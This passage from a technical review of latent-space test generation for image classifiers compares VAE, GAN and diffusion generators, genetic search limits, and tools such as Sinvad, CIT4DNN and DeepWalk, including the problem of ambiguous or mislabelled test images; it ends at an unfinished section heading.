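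Newer web-trained models are not always better in this respect. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) generated pictures of 200 ImageNet classes with each of thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, trained classifiers on these pictures alone, and tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was only the class name, newer models followed prompts better, but classifiers trained on their pictures performed worse. The pictures were attractive but left out much of the variety in the real data. Prompting with detailed captions, which the language model GPT-4.1-nano wrote from real photographs, restored some of that variety.

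That experiment concerned training images, but the same lack of variety would affect tests. A tester who asks a recent model for "pizza" may get a hundred attractive, correctly labelled images that all look much the same. Classifiers trained on real photographs also did comparatively well on the synthetic images, which suggests that such images are easy to classify when used as seeds.

Class conditioning means giving the model the desired class as a separate input. The test generator can then change the latent code while keeping the class input fixed, which should make a 9 less likely to turn into a 4. In the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, the GANs took a class label and Stable Diffusion took a prompt naming the class, while the VAEs had no class input. Conditioning does not guarantee that the image shows the requested class. BigGAN was given the teddy bear class throughout the search,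 but raters saw a teddy bear in only about a third of its valid images.

### Real seeds and sampled seeds

An encoder lets the tester start from a real image that a person has already labelled. The VAE-based generators in the benchmark started from test-set images. Duan and colleagues also start from labelled images, but use a variant of the VAE that replaces each part of the latent code with the nearest entry in a learned list.

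Encoding an image loses some of it, even without an edit. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and trained a classifier on the results. Its accuracy on untouched photographs was 70.5 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for a classifier trained on the originals. When they kept only the fine detail of the images, the figures were 37.6 and 51.6 per cent. The autoencoder therefore preserves shapes but loses much of the texture, so a classifier that relies on texture may fail on an unedited reconstruction.

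GANs and text-to-image models usually start from a random code, so nobody has labelled the seed, and the generator may not have drawn the class that the tester requested. The benchmark keeps only seeds that the classifier labels as requested, and Weissl and colleagues make a similar check on most of their starting images. This uses the program under test to check its own tests, with two bad effects:

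- If the model draws a good 9 and the classifier returns 4, the classifier has made a real mistake, and the check throws it away.
- If the model draws a 4 when asked for a 9 and the classifier wrongly returns 9, the seed passes. A later edit may lead the classifier to return 4, and the generator then reports a failure at the moment when the classifier gets the answer right.

In a related case, Merabishvili and colleagues sampled a digit that people could not recognise before any edit, yet the classifier gave it the requested label. Truncation to ψ = 0.55 made the digit readable and changed the classifier's answer. People would have had to look at both the seed and the finished test to tell which one the classifier had got wrong.

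Diffusion models can also edit real images. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from real images on which the system under test already meets a written requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in its lane. The diffusion model then changes something irrelevant to the requirement, such as that vehicle's colour. The starting image's meaning is known, so only the edit can make the test invalid. Mozumder and colleagues assume that the edit does not move the vehicle.

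### A benchmark of three model types

Earlier comparisons changed the generative model and the search method together. In a 2025 benchmark, Maryam and colleagues instead ran the same genetic search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. The five tasks were MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 objects and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. The classifiers' listed accuracy was 99.46 per cent for MNIST, 95.20 for SVHN, 86.38 for CIFAR-10 and 75.00 for ImageNet.

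For each task, each model produced 100 seeds. The search kept 25 variants of a seed at a time and ran for up to 250 rounds, stopping at the first misclassified image. Maryam and colleagues ran everything with both a small and a large initial step, equal to a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the range of values in each model's codes. The search doubled the step whenever a round brought no improvement. 364 people judged the misclassified images, with two people judging each image.

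The table gives four counts for each combination: seeds that the classifier labelled as requested, misclassified images found from those seeds, images that both raters considered valid, and valid images that kept the label. The last two counts exclude images on which the raters disagreed about validity.

| Task | First step | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small | 99, 4, 2, 2 | 99, 8, 6, 5 | 87, 44, 20, 6 |
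| MNIST | large | 99, 99, 73, 36 | 99, 96, 67, 42 | 87, 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | small | 66, 33, 17, 7 | 84, 36, 11, 5 | 95, 66, 26, 15 |
| SVHN | large | 66, 66, 26, 8 | 84, 83, 30, 15 | 95, 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | small | 39, 32, 17, 5 | 69, 46, 21, 4 | 87, 78, 47, 29 |
| CIFAR-10 | large | 39, 39, 12, 4 | 69, 69, 22, 5 | 87, 87, 54, 37 |
| Teddy bear | small | 14, 14, 11, 9 | 85, 85, 63, 23 | 87, 86, 79, 39 |
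| Teddy bear | large | 14, 14, 14, 9 | 85, 85, 71, 23 | 87, 87, 82, 46 |
| Pizza | small | 25, 25, 23, 21 | 99, 87, 77, 36 | 73, 71, 70, 65 |
| Pizza | large | 25, 25, 20, 15 | 99, 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 73, 63 |

With large steps, nearly every usable seed led to a misclassified image, so the second count is almost no help in judging which model is better. On MNIST, the diffusion model turned all 87 of its seeds into apparent failures, but only 12 of those images were valid and still showed the right digit, compared with 42 for the GAN and 36 for the VAE. On CIFAR-10, diffusion did best, with 37 such images to the GAN's 5 and the VAE's 4. Maryam and colleagues report a 32-fold advantage for diffusion over GANs on CIFAR-10, but the counts in their paper and conference slides give an advantage of about sevenfold.

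The models' images fail at different stages. With photographs, the VAE's main problem is producing usable seeds. The classifier recognised only 14 of 100 real teddy bear pictures after the VAE had encoded and decoded them. BigGAN had plenty of teddy bear seeds, and most of its misclassified images were valid, but nearly two thirds of those valid images no longer showed a teddy bear. For most of the diffusion model's MNIST images, at least one of the two raters did not accept the image as a digit.

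The VAE's valid pizza images kept their label 91 per cent of the time with small steps, almost as often as the diffusion model's, but that was 21 images against 65. The VAE's few ImageNet seeds also failed suspiciously fast. With large steps, the search needed an average of 1.36 rounds for a teddy bear, compared with 26.38 for BigGAN. Maryam and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's smooth latent space. A simpler explanation is that the reconstructions were so blurred that the classifier only just recognised them, and almost any change was enough to cause an error. If so, the failures are better evidence of the effect of blur than of how the classifier handles unusual teddy bears.

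### What the images cost

| Data set | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 min; 0.27 ms | 9 min; 0.70 ms | 405 min; 961 ms |
| SVHN | 93 min; 4.07 ms | 86 min; 1.75 ms | 572 min; 1,213 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 423 min; 2.51 ms | 450 min; 1.73 ms | 362 min; 1,903 ms |
| ImageNet | 2,521 min; 11.92 ms | 21,600 min; 20.68 ms | 30 min; 1,946 ms |

Each cell gives the training time, followed by the average time to generate one image. BigGAN took 21,600 minutes (15 days) to train. The diffusion model's 30 minutes on ImageNet cover only fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model, not the original training of Stable Diffusion.

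In the benchmark's timings, diffusion is 94 times slower at generating images than the GAN on ImageNet and more than 3,500 times slower than the VAE on MNIST. *GIFTbench*, a 2026 paper by Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues that packages the benchmark as a tool, describes diffusion as only up to ten times slower.

A search generates many images for each test, so these differences add up. On CIFAR-10 with large steps, the diffusion search ran for an average of 14 rounds of 25 images. At the listed speed, that takes about 11 minutes per seed, or about 16 hours for all 87 seeds. The GAN's whole run would take little more than a minute. Even on CIFAR-10, the GAN needs much less computing time per label-preserving failure, at roughly 15 seconds compared with 26 minutes for the diffusion model.

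The diffusion model can save raters' time, however. A rater has to look at about 14 of the GAN's apparent failures to find one that kept its label, but at only two or three of the diffusion model's. For photographs, where most of a small GAN's output is unusable, it will often be better to spend more on computation and less on raters. For digits, the diffusion model is slower and a larger share of its output is unusable.

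### Why the order reverses

Part of the explanation is how much detail each model has to generate. A digit is a few strokes on a plain background, and a slightly blurred 5 is still recognizable. In more complex images, blur removes the details that identify the object, and the VAE's usable seeds fell from 99 on MNIST to 66 on SVHN, 39 on CIFAR-10 and 14 or 25 on ImageNet. The small GAN also lost seeds on CIFAR-10. The GAN's count recovered on ImageNet, where Maryam and colleagues switched to the much larger BigGAN.

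The diffusion model's trouble with MNIST needs a different explanation, and Maryam and colleagues offer two: that simple images contain too little detail for the diffusion process, and that Stable Diffusion was trained on colour pictures and had to adapt to grey ones. The second looks more likely. *GANji* (Hamel and Busch, 2025) compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on 10,314 Japanese characters, which are also made of simple strokes. The diffusion model's images resembled the real characters most closely, though it took over 2,000 times as long to make them. Hamel and Busch didn't edit the characters or check their labels, but their result suggests that simple images aren't a problem for diffusion models in general. The trouble with MNIST probably comes from using a model trained on web pictures and fine-tuned on digits for five passes.

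Pretraining also favours Stable Diffusion on photographs, because it had seen far more pictures than the VAEs and GANs, which learned only from the classifier's training set. For ImageNet, Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on teddy bears and on pizzas, whereas BigGAN models all 1,000 classes. The benchmark therefore shows that a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion is a good choice for testing classifiers of everyday objects, but not how much of its advantage comes from the diffusion process and how much from the extra data and specialisation.

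The seeds differed too. The VAEs started from real images labelled by people, and the other models started from sampled images. The raters saw only the final misclassified images, so some of the GAN's 40 or so valid "teddy bears" that showed no teddy bear may have come from seeds that didn't show one either. Ratings of the unedited seeds would have shown whether this happened.

The two step sizes were also not equivalent across models. On MNIST, the small step gave 44 apparent failures with diffusion but only 4 with the VAE, so moving by the same fraction of each model's range clearly didn't change the images by the same amount. This affects how the models rank. On SVHN, whose house numbers are between digits and photographs in complexity, step size mattered as much as the choice of model. Diffusion gave the most label-preserving failures with small steps (15, against 7 and 5 for the other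 two models) and the fewest with large steps (4, against 15 for the GAN and 8 for the VAE).

### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion v1.5 dates from 2022, and open image generators have improved since then. *GenSyn10* (2026) builds its collection of synthetic images with FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, which were among the top open models in early 2026. It excludes even the later Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from the main set, partly because of its lower image quality. The autoencoders inside latent diffusion models have also improved. *DiffusionBench* (2026) compares autoencoders while keeping the main network and training recipe fixed. It uses FID, which measures how closely a set of generated images matches real ones (lower is better). The FLUX.2 autoencoder had the best FID, at 1.37. The REPA-E autoencoders reached about 1.5 to 1.6, and the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder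 scored worse.

Weissl and colleagues used a REPA-E model for ImageNet in their test generator, HyNeA. They compared HyNeA with the Stable Diffusion v1.5 method from the benchmark and with Mimicry, a generator based on StyleGAN. All three methods started from sampled images. Twenty raters judged whether the images had kept their label and how realistic they were.

| Generator | Generative model | Images rated | Label kept | Realism |
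|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | REPA-E diffusion | 20 | 79% | 0.75 |
| Benchmark method | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 4 | 46% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry | StyleGAN | 20 | 29% | 0.39 |

The lead over Mimicry is large enough to take seriously, although the raters agreed with one another only moderately. Four images are too few to say much about Stable Diffusion. Weissl and colleagues included two classes, pizza and teddy bear. In the benchmark, 86 to 93 per cent of Stable Diffusion's valid pizza images kept their label, but only 49 to 56 per cent of its valid teddy bear images did.

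The comparison involved a different search method as well as a newer model. HyNeA uses the classifier's gradients to calculate how to change the image, while the other two methods try many variants and keep the best. Against one of the ImageNet classifiers, HyNeA needed about 25 classifier runs per test, compared with 700 for the Stable Diffusion method and 2,500 for Mimicry. A fair test of the generative model alone would use Mimicry's search with a modern diffusion model. Weissl and colleagues didn't run that experiment, but they estimated that it would take about 19 minutes per ImageNet test, compared with two minutes or less for Mimicry with StyleGAN.

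## Searching the latent space within learned limits

Random sampling finds few mistakes in a classifier that is right on 99 per cent of images, so most test generators search for them. They make many slightly different versions of a latent code, keep the ones that bring the classifier closest to a different prediction, and change those again. Repeated changes can move a code out of the region where the generative model has learned to generate images, so the search needs limits.

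### One search, step by step

Maryam and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidates by selecting and recombining them, much as breeders do with animals. Take a seed whose picture the classifier correctly labels 9. The search makes 25 copies of the seed's code *z* and adds different noise to each:

z′ = z + δε

The vector ε holds one random number for each entry of the code, from a standard normal distribution, and δ is the step size. The generative model decodes the 25 codes, the classifier scores the images, and each code gets a fitness:

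fitness = score of the expected class − highest score of any other class

If the classifier gives an image 0.62 for 9, 0.30 for 4 and less for every other digit, the fitness is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. The search looks for low values. An image with 0.44 for 9 and 0.49 for 4 has a fitness of −0.05. The classifier now labels the image 4, which is an apparent failure, and the search stops.

Until that happens, the search keeps the ten codes with the lowest fitness and makes 15 new ones by crossover. For each new code, it picks two of the ten at random, cuts both at the same position, and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. It then adds fresh noise and moves any entry outside a fixed range back to the edge of that range. The ten old codes and the 15 new ones go into the next round.

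The step size δ doubles when the best fitness is exactly the same as in the previous round and returns to its initial value when the fitness changes at all. Ten rounds without change therefore multiply the step by 1,024, but a search whose fitness falls by 0.0001 per round keeps the initial step until the rounds run out. This may be what happened on MNIST with the small initial step. Those searches lasted an average of 245 of the 250 rounds with the VAE and 242 with the GAN, and most found nothing. With an initial step ten times as large, the averages fell to 63 rounds with the VAE and 107 with the GAN, and nearly every search succeeded.

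### What the fitness rewards

The fitness depends only on the classifier's scores, so it does not distinguish a real change of class from a mistake by the classifier. Suppose two edited 9s both have a fitness of 0.32, but one has an intact loop and the other has a loop that has begun to open. The search is equally likely to keep either one.

If the classifier is accurate, the search progresses more easily by opening the loop of the 9, because opening it further steadily raises the score for 4. An intact 9 leads to a failure only if the classifier has a flaw nearby. The search also stops at the first negative value, where people are often unsure about the digit too.

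### Sinvad

Sinvad, one of the latent editors in the earlier comparisons, comes from *SINVAD* by Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), who extended the work in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024). It encodes a test image with a VAE and runs a genetic search, but with a different fitness:

- If the classifier's answer hasn't changed, the fitness is infinite.
- If it has changed, the fitness is the distance between the new code and the seed's code.

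Sinvad therefore works in the opposite direction from the benchmark's search. It begins with large random jumps, some of which change the classifier's prediction, and then moves back as close to the seed as it can without restoring the original prediction. The 2024 version also resets some of the changed entries to the seed's values, which keeps only the changes needed for the new prediction and speeds up the search. Duan and colleagues describe Sinvad's updates as "unconstrained or boundary-oriented". The search can move a code anywhere in the latent space, but its fitness function favours codes near the classifier's decision boundary.

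Kang and colleagues first compared searching pixels with searching latent codes for an image that would produce a chosen amount of "surprise", a measure of how far the network's internal response is from its responses to training images. The pixel search produced an image resembling television static, while the latent search reached the same fitness with a recognisable digit. Sinvad also reliably finds images near the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier's top two scores differed by an average of 0.064 on Sinvad's images, compared with 0.996 on ordinary MNIST test images.

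In 2024, Kang and colleagues tested whether people find these images ambiguous as well. They took 100 digits and 100 handwritten letters as seeds. For each seed, Sinvad made an image on the boundary between two classes, and two pixel-editing methods made images on the boundary between the same two classes. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled each class, and the confusion score was

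5 − |first rating − second rating|

An image rated 5 as a 7 and 1 as a 9 has a confusion score of 1, while one rated 3 for both scores 5. Sinvad's image was the most confusing, ahead of both pixel edits and the original, in 55 per cent of the comparisons for digits and 58 per cent for letters. The images weren't noise, which would have been rated low for both classes. The two ratings for Sinvad's digits added up to 6.12 on average, compared with 6.24 for real digits.

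Kang and colleagues see this confusion as a success. They argue that a pixel search can exploit quirks of the network without changing what people see, but a search in a space of realistic images can confuse a good classifier only by making an image that is itself confusing. If they are right, Sinvad is a poor tool for finding mistakes, because an image that people can't place between a 7 and a 9 has no correct label to check the classifier against. The argument fits Riccio and Tonella's results from human raters, in which only 58 per cent of Sinvad's valid MNIST digits kept their label.

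Sinvad looks better suited to finding pairs of classes that a network confuses. For each pair, Kang and colleagues tried 1,000 times to turn an image of the first class into one that the network would label as the second, and counted the successes. They then trained networks on data in which they had swapped some labels, for instance between 0 and 1. When at most 10 per cent of labels were swapped, the share swapped had an average correlation of 0.877 with Sinvad's success rate on MNIST, but only 0.525 with the error rate on the ordinary test set. Above 20 per cent, the two measures did about equally well. This use compares only how often the search succeeds, so no single image has to be a true failure.

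It isn't clear how often Sinvad can change a classifier's answer. Duan and colleagues allowed it 10,000 tests for each of 100 seeds, and it succeeded for only 29 to 44 per cent of the seeds, depending on the data set and classifier. Mzoughi and colleagues had reported 89 per cent on MNIST, so the success rate must depend heavily on the set-up.

### Drawing the label first

*Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that uses no seeds. It picks a class and a latent code at random and gives both to a class-conditioned VAE, which generates an image with that class as its intended label. If the classifier returns a different label, a person answers yes or no to whether the image shows the intended class, which is easier than labelling it from scratch.

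In an ordinary VAE, the codes of real images never match the standard normal distribution exactly, so some random codes fall where the decoder had little training. Byun and colleagues therefore train a second VAE on the codes from the first. The second decoder turns a random code into a realistic first-stage code, which the first decoder turns into an image.

They compared sampling codes at random with searching for codes whose images made the classifier uncertain. They measured this uncertainty by switching off random neurons and recording how much the classifier's answer varied. Each method ran until it had found 1,000 apparent failures. The second data set, Fashion-MNIST, consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

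| | MNIST, random | MNIST, search | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 300,256 | 3,324 | 12,128 | 3,617 |
| Running time | 5 min 42 s | 17 min 50 s | 6 min 57 s | 23 min 13 s |
| Apparent failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Realistic and correctly labelled | 663 | 310 | 687 | 542 |

On MNIST, the search raised the share of generated images that failed from 1 in 300 to almost 1 in 3, but more than two thirds of its failures were bad tests. Checking each image took 1.7 seconds. Including that time, random sampling produced about 20 true failures per minute and the search about seven. An ambiguous image naturally makes a classifier uncertain, so this search has the same fault as one that uses the classifier's scores.

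Random sampling is a useful baseline, but surprisingly few studies of latent search include it. It needs a fast decoder. Generating 300,256 MNIST images would take more than three days at the speed of the benchmark's diffusion model. The decoder must also produce realistic images. Byun and colleagues gave no failure counts for CIFAR-10 or for a set of runway photographs because their VAEs couldn't do this reliably for either dataset.

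### How codes leave the learned region

A GAN trains on random codes, usually standard normal ones, and nothing in its training prepares it for codes unlike those. The benchmark's GAN for digits uses codes of 100 numbers. The length of such a code is

‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₀₀²)

The square of each entry averages 1, so the 100 squares sum to about 100 and the code's length is about 10. More than 99 per cent of codes have a length between 8 and 12, so typical codes lie in a thin shell around the centre. Codes near the centre practically never occur, even though 0 is the most likely value of each entry, because all 100 entries would have to be near 0 at once.

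Noise pushes a code out of this shell. A step with δ = 0.5 adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the variance of each entry (here, its average squared value). Ten independent steps raise the variance from 1 to 3.5, and the length becomes √(100 × 3.5), or about 18.7. Practically no codes of that length occur in the generator's training. Sinvad's first jumps have a similar effect. Its MNIST codes have 400 entries, so if they are roughly standard normal, their usual length is 20, and noise of size 1 in every entry raises it to about 28.

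The benchmark's first steps are much smaller than 0.5. If the entries range from about −4.4 to 4.4, the larger first step is 0.0088, and 250 independent steps of that size would lengthen a code by only 1 per cent. But six doublings in a row bring the step to 0.56, so the main risk of overlong codes comes from searches that stall. Selection can add to this risk. If longer codes lower the fitness, the surviving changes all point outwards instead of partly cancelling.

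The shell is relatively thinner for longer codes. A diffusion model's starting noise of 16,384 numbers has a length of about 128, and the standard deviation of that length is still about 0.7. If edits raise the variance of the entries by 10 per cent, the length becomes 134, almost nine standard deviations above the typical length.

### Limits on entries, length and density

Maryam and colleagues took the idea of limiting the search range from Dunn and colleagues. The limits are the smallest and largest values seen during the model's training, and preliminary experiments showed that they were essential for keeping images valid.

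Such bounds stop any single entry from reaching 20, but they hardly affect the drift in length. The largest of 100,000 standard normal numbers (1,000 codes of 100) is usually about 4.4, so the bounds would be about ±4.4. In a code that ten steps have stretched to length 18.7, only about two of the 100 entries lie outside those bounds, and clipping them shortens the code to about 18.4. A code with 4 in every position is within the bounds, although its length is 40.

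Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across their models that a larger first step harms validity or label preservation, which they attribute partly to the bounds. For the diffusion model's house-number images, however, the rates of validity and label preservation both fell with the larger step.

A tester can control the length directly by rescaling each new code to the usual length. Another way is to shrink the old code slightly before adding the noise:

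z′ = √(1 − δ²) z + δε, with δ between 0 and 1

The shrinking removes as much variance as the noise adds, so without selection a typical 100-number code stays near length 10 after any number of steps. This keeps the code's length typical of those used in training, but it doesn't ensure that the class stays the same, because codes for 4s and 9s have the same usual length.

Byun and colleagues instead tried to favour probable codes by summing exp(−u_i²) over all the entries u_i of a code and preferring high totals. This fits the geometry badly, because the total is highest when every entry is 0, in the empty middle of the shell. Another problem is that a single extreme entry lowers the total by at most 1, out of a maximum of 32 for a 32-entry code. The true normal density multiplies the contributions of the entries, so one extreme value would reduce it to almost nothing. Their scoring may have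 contributed to the search's poor results, although the preference for uncertain images would be enough to explain them.

### CIT4DNN: rare codes on purpose

Rare inputs are often the ones that testers care about, such as a digit with an unusual combination of slant and thickness. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, use the shell to find them. Their tool doesn't look at the classifier's scores when it chooses codes. It plans a set of codes in advance:

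1. It divides the values of each entry into intervals of equal probability, usually 20.
2. It chooses a band of code lengths that contains a stated share of all codes. For MNIST codes with nine entries, lengths from 1.3 to 4.9 contain 99 per cent.
3. It builds a list of interval combinations. For any three entries, every combination of their intervals appears somewhere in the list, unless no code in the band could have it.
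4. It picks a random code from each combination. If the code's length falls outside the band, a constraint solver finds one that satisfies both conditions.
5. It decodes the codes into images.

In a two-entry example from the paper, the band of allowed lengths runs from 2.90 to 3.26. One combination requires the first entry to be between −0.67 and 0 and the second between 0.67 and 3.25. The first random pick is too short, so the solver replaces it with (−0.2, 3.0), whose length is 3.01.

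Step 3 comes from combinatorial testing of ordinary software, which covers every combination of any few settings because covering every combination of all the settings would take too long. Nine entries with 20 intervals each have 512 billion full combinations, but CIT4DNN covers all the possible three-way ones with 14,658 tests. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa had already used a VAE's latent space in *Input Distribution Coverage* to measure how much of the input distribution a test set covers. CIT4DNN generates tests that meet such a measure by design. The list depends only on the number of entries and the chosen settings, so testers can reuse it with another generative model whose codes have the same length.

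To generate rare inputs, the tool draws codes from two thin bands, one of unusually short codes and one of unusually long ones. Dola and colleagues counted a failure whenever two MNIST classifiers gave different answers. The two disagreed on 5 per cent of the tests from the usual band, 11 per cent of those from a rarer region, and 20 per cent of those from the rarest, which contains about one code in 10,000.

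These figures show that rare codes produce more disagreement, but not that they produce more mistakes. Dola and colleagues used automatic measures and their own inspection to compare the realism of CIT4DNN's images with that of the VAE's random samples, but only for the usual band. If the codes of MNIST's 60,000 training images follow the normal distribution, only about six of them fall in the rarest region, so the decoder had very little to learn from there. CIT4DNN generated 16,073 tests in that region. Some of the extra disagreements may come from unusual but readable digits, and others from shapes that aren't digits. Someone would have to look at the images to find out.

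CIT4DNN finds disagreements much faster than Sinvad. When Duan and colleagues gave each tool 10,000 tests, two classifiers disagreed on 2,696 of CIT4DNN's clothing images and 676 of Sinvad's. For images of house numbers, the counts were 2,463 for CIT4DNN and 738 for Sinvad. CIT4DNN doesn't use the classifiers' scores, so it also doesn't steer images towards a change of class, but its images come without labels.

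### What DeepWalk proves

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) claim in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* that their mutated images are provably valid, not just plausible. Their tool, DeepWalk, gives each class its own manifold, the low-dimensional surface on which that class's images lie, and moves latent codes along it. For example, it can make a border collie turn its head or lie down while keeping the image on the border collie manifold. DeepWalk also handles sound and text, and it did better than earlier tools in 92 of 95 measurements.

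The argument for separate manifolds starts from a real difficulty. A generative model's decoder is continuous, so as a code moves gradually from a car to a cat, the picture has to pass through something that is neither. Yuan and colleagues define validity, α, as the share of generated images that lie on the manifolds of real data. Using an earlier theorem, they show that

α ≤ exp(−(D / 2L) × √(2 ln(Kβ)))

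Here *K* is the number of manifolds, β is the share of them that the generated images cover, *D* is the smallest distance between two manifolds, and *L* is the limit on how fast the image can change as the latent code changes. More classes mean more gaps between manifolds and a lower upper bound on validity. Yuan and colleagues conclude that for ImageNet's 1,000 classes this bound is negligible, and that earlier latent methods can produce only meaningless images.

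That conclusion depends on D / 2L. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 lowers the ceiling from 12 to 2 per cent if the ratio is 1, but only from 81 to 69 per cent if it is 0.1. In the benchmark, raters found most of BigGAN's misclassified images valid, so a single model for all 1,000 classes can do well in practice. BigGAN's separate class input lets it switch from cars to cats without crossing the gap between them, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumption of one continuous code.

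With one manifold per class, *K* is 1, the logarithm is 0, and the ceiling rises to 100 per cent. This removes one obstacle to validity but does not guarantee any particular level of it.

The second part of the proof concerns sensitivity, which is how strongly an image reacts to a tiny change in its code. Codes between manifolds tend to be highly sensitive, so DeepWalk discards the most sensitive ones. If it discards a share τ of all images, and the discarded images that were off the manifold make up a share *p* of all images, validity becomes

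(α − τ + p) / (1 − τ)

This is higher than α as long as the discarded images are worse than average. The proof relies on earlier theoretical and experimental work for that condition. The guaranteed gain is small because Yuan and colleagues discard less than 1 per cent of images. If validity started at 80 per cent, discarding 1 per cent of images would raise it to only 80.8 per cent, even if every discarded image was invalid.

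Neither result addresses whether the labels are correct. The definition counts an image as valid if it lies on any of the manifolds, so a 9 that has become a perfect 4 is still valid. Keeping the classes apart should prevent most such changes in practice, but a model trained only on 9s can still learn to draw the open-topped 9s that some people write, which a rater may read as 4s.

### Signs that a search has gone wrong

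In every round, the search can record the best fitness, the step size, the lengths of the codes and the number of entries at their limits. Many problems are visible in these values. For example, comparing the code lengths with those of freshly drawn codes reveals drift before anyone looks at an image.

| Sign | Likely cause | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness falls slowly until the rounds run out | The first step is too small | Multiply the first step by ten |
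| Fitness stays at exactly 1 while the step doubles | The computer rounds very confident scores to 1, so all codes look equally good | Calculate the fitness from the raw scores before softmax |
| Most seeds fail within a round or two | The step is too large, or the classifier barely recognises the unedited pictures | Reduce the step; if that doesn't help, use a better decoder |
| Codes become much longer or shorter than fresh ones | Noise is building up, or the fitness favours unusual lengths | Rescale the codes after each step |
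| Many entries sit exactly at their limits | The step has doubled too often | Set a maximum step size |
| All 25 codes become nearly identical | Selection is too strict | Keep more than ten codes per round |
| Unedited pictures already show another class | The latent code has too few entries | Train a model with longer codes |

Kang and colleagues give an example of the last problem, in which VAEs with very small codes turned an unusual 7 into a 3, a 9 or a 4 before any search had begun. For MNIST-like images, a classifier's accuracy on the decoded pictures levelled off once codes had about ten entries, and fell when they had more entries than the image had pixels. They suggest using a short code from the range where accuracy is level, because a smaller space is quicker to search. Small photographs needed a better type of VAE. A classifier with 67.4 per cent accuracy on the originals scored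 59.5 per cent on reconstructions from a very deep VAE and 32.6 per cent on those from a simple one.

None of these numbers can be used to detect a clean picture of the wrong class. A maximum distance from the seed is the setting most likely to help, but the search then finds fewer failures. In the benchmark's MNIST searches, valid images from the VAE and the GAN kept their label more often with the small first step, but there were only eight such images, and the diffusion model showed no such advantage on CIFAR-10. Testers therefore have to choose the distance by looking at a sample of images for each data set and model.

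## Moving an image towards another class

Several newer methods move the seed's latent code towards a second class, the rival, instead of in a random direction. This finds the classifier's boundary quickly, because as a 9 gradually turns into a 4, the classifier must at some point stop labelling it a 9. At some point people also stop seeing a 9, so these methods run a particular risk of producing images for which the seed's label is wrong.

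### Why testers pick a rival

Some pairs of classes are not worth testing. Weissl and colleagues, who built the generator Mimicry, give the example of a handwritten 7, which can be close to a 1 or a 5 but probably not to an 8. A search that treats all classes alike wastes time on pairs like 7 and 8. In ordinary software, a tester who knows the limits of an input tries the values at and just inside them. Images have no written limits of this kind, but a tester can use the classifier's scores to find which class boundaries are likely to be close. If the second-highest score for an image of a 5 is for the class 6, the boundary between the two classes is probably near that image.

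The risk to the label is easiest to see on a straight path from the seed's code *z* to the code *z_r* of a rival image:

z(t) = (1 − t) z + t z_r, with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0 the image is the seed, a 9, and at t = 1 it is a 4. If the classifier changes its answer at t = 0.35 and people change theirs at t = 0.50, every image between those points is a true failure, because people still read a 9 and the classifier returns 4.

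Now suppose people switch from reading a 9 to reading a 4 at 0.35, and the classifier switches at 0.50. Between 0.35 and 0.50 the classifier is again wrong, because it still returns 9 for images that people read as a 4. A generator that reuses the seed's label misses these mistakes and reports only the images beyond 0.50, which the classifier labels correctly.

### Images with no single right answer

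People don't all switch from labelling the image a 9 to labelling it a 4 at the same point, so some images on the path have more than one defensible label. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being correct. They expect a good classifier's boundary to run through these images. Where the boundary runs outside them, the classifier mislabels clear images. An image at the boundary is therefore evidence of a fault only if people find it unambiguous.

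AmbiGuess, a tool by Weiss and colleagues, deliberately makes ambiguous images by moving between two classes, as test generators do. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes and pushes the two classes' codes into separate clusters, centred for example on (−3, 0) and (3, 0). It then draws codes from the nearly empty space between the clusters. The team trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits and tested them on new ambiguous ones. The classifiers' first choice matched the label in 53 per cent of cases, and one of their first two choices matched it in 98 per cent.

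AmbiGuess uses separate autoencoders because a path between two classes can cross a third. Weiss and colleagues show an ordinary VAE in which the line from the 0s to the 7s runs through the 4s. A tester who mixes a 0 with a 7 in that model could get a perfect 4, for which the labels 0 and 7 would both be wrong.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, asked people to identify digits in images generated near classifiers' decision boundaries. They steered a diffusion model to produce images that one classifier rated as equally likely to be either of two digits, or that two classifiers labelled as different digits. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. People's answers varied on more than half of the images. On close to 80 per cent of the images, at least four fifths of the answers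 were one of the two target digits. A single slip among the six or so answers for each image was enough to produce disagreement, so the share of images with varied answers probably overstates the ambiguity.

Classifier scores alone were a poor guide to which of these images people disagreed about. For one network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.08. It rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues trained the network further on people's answers. A tester therefore can't rely on an ordinary classifier's scores to filter out ambiguous images, but a network trained on human answers might be able to.

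### How Mimicry mixes two codes

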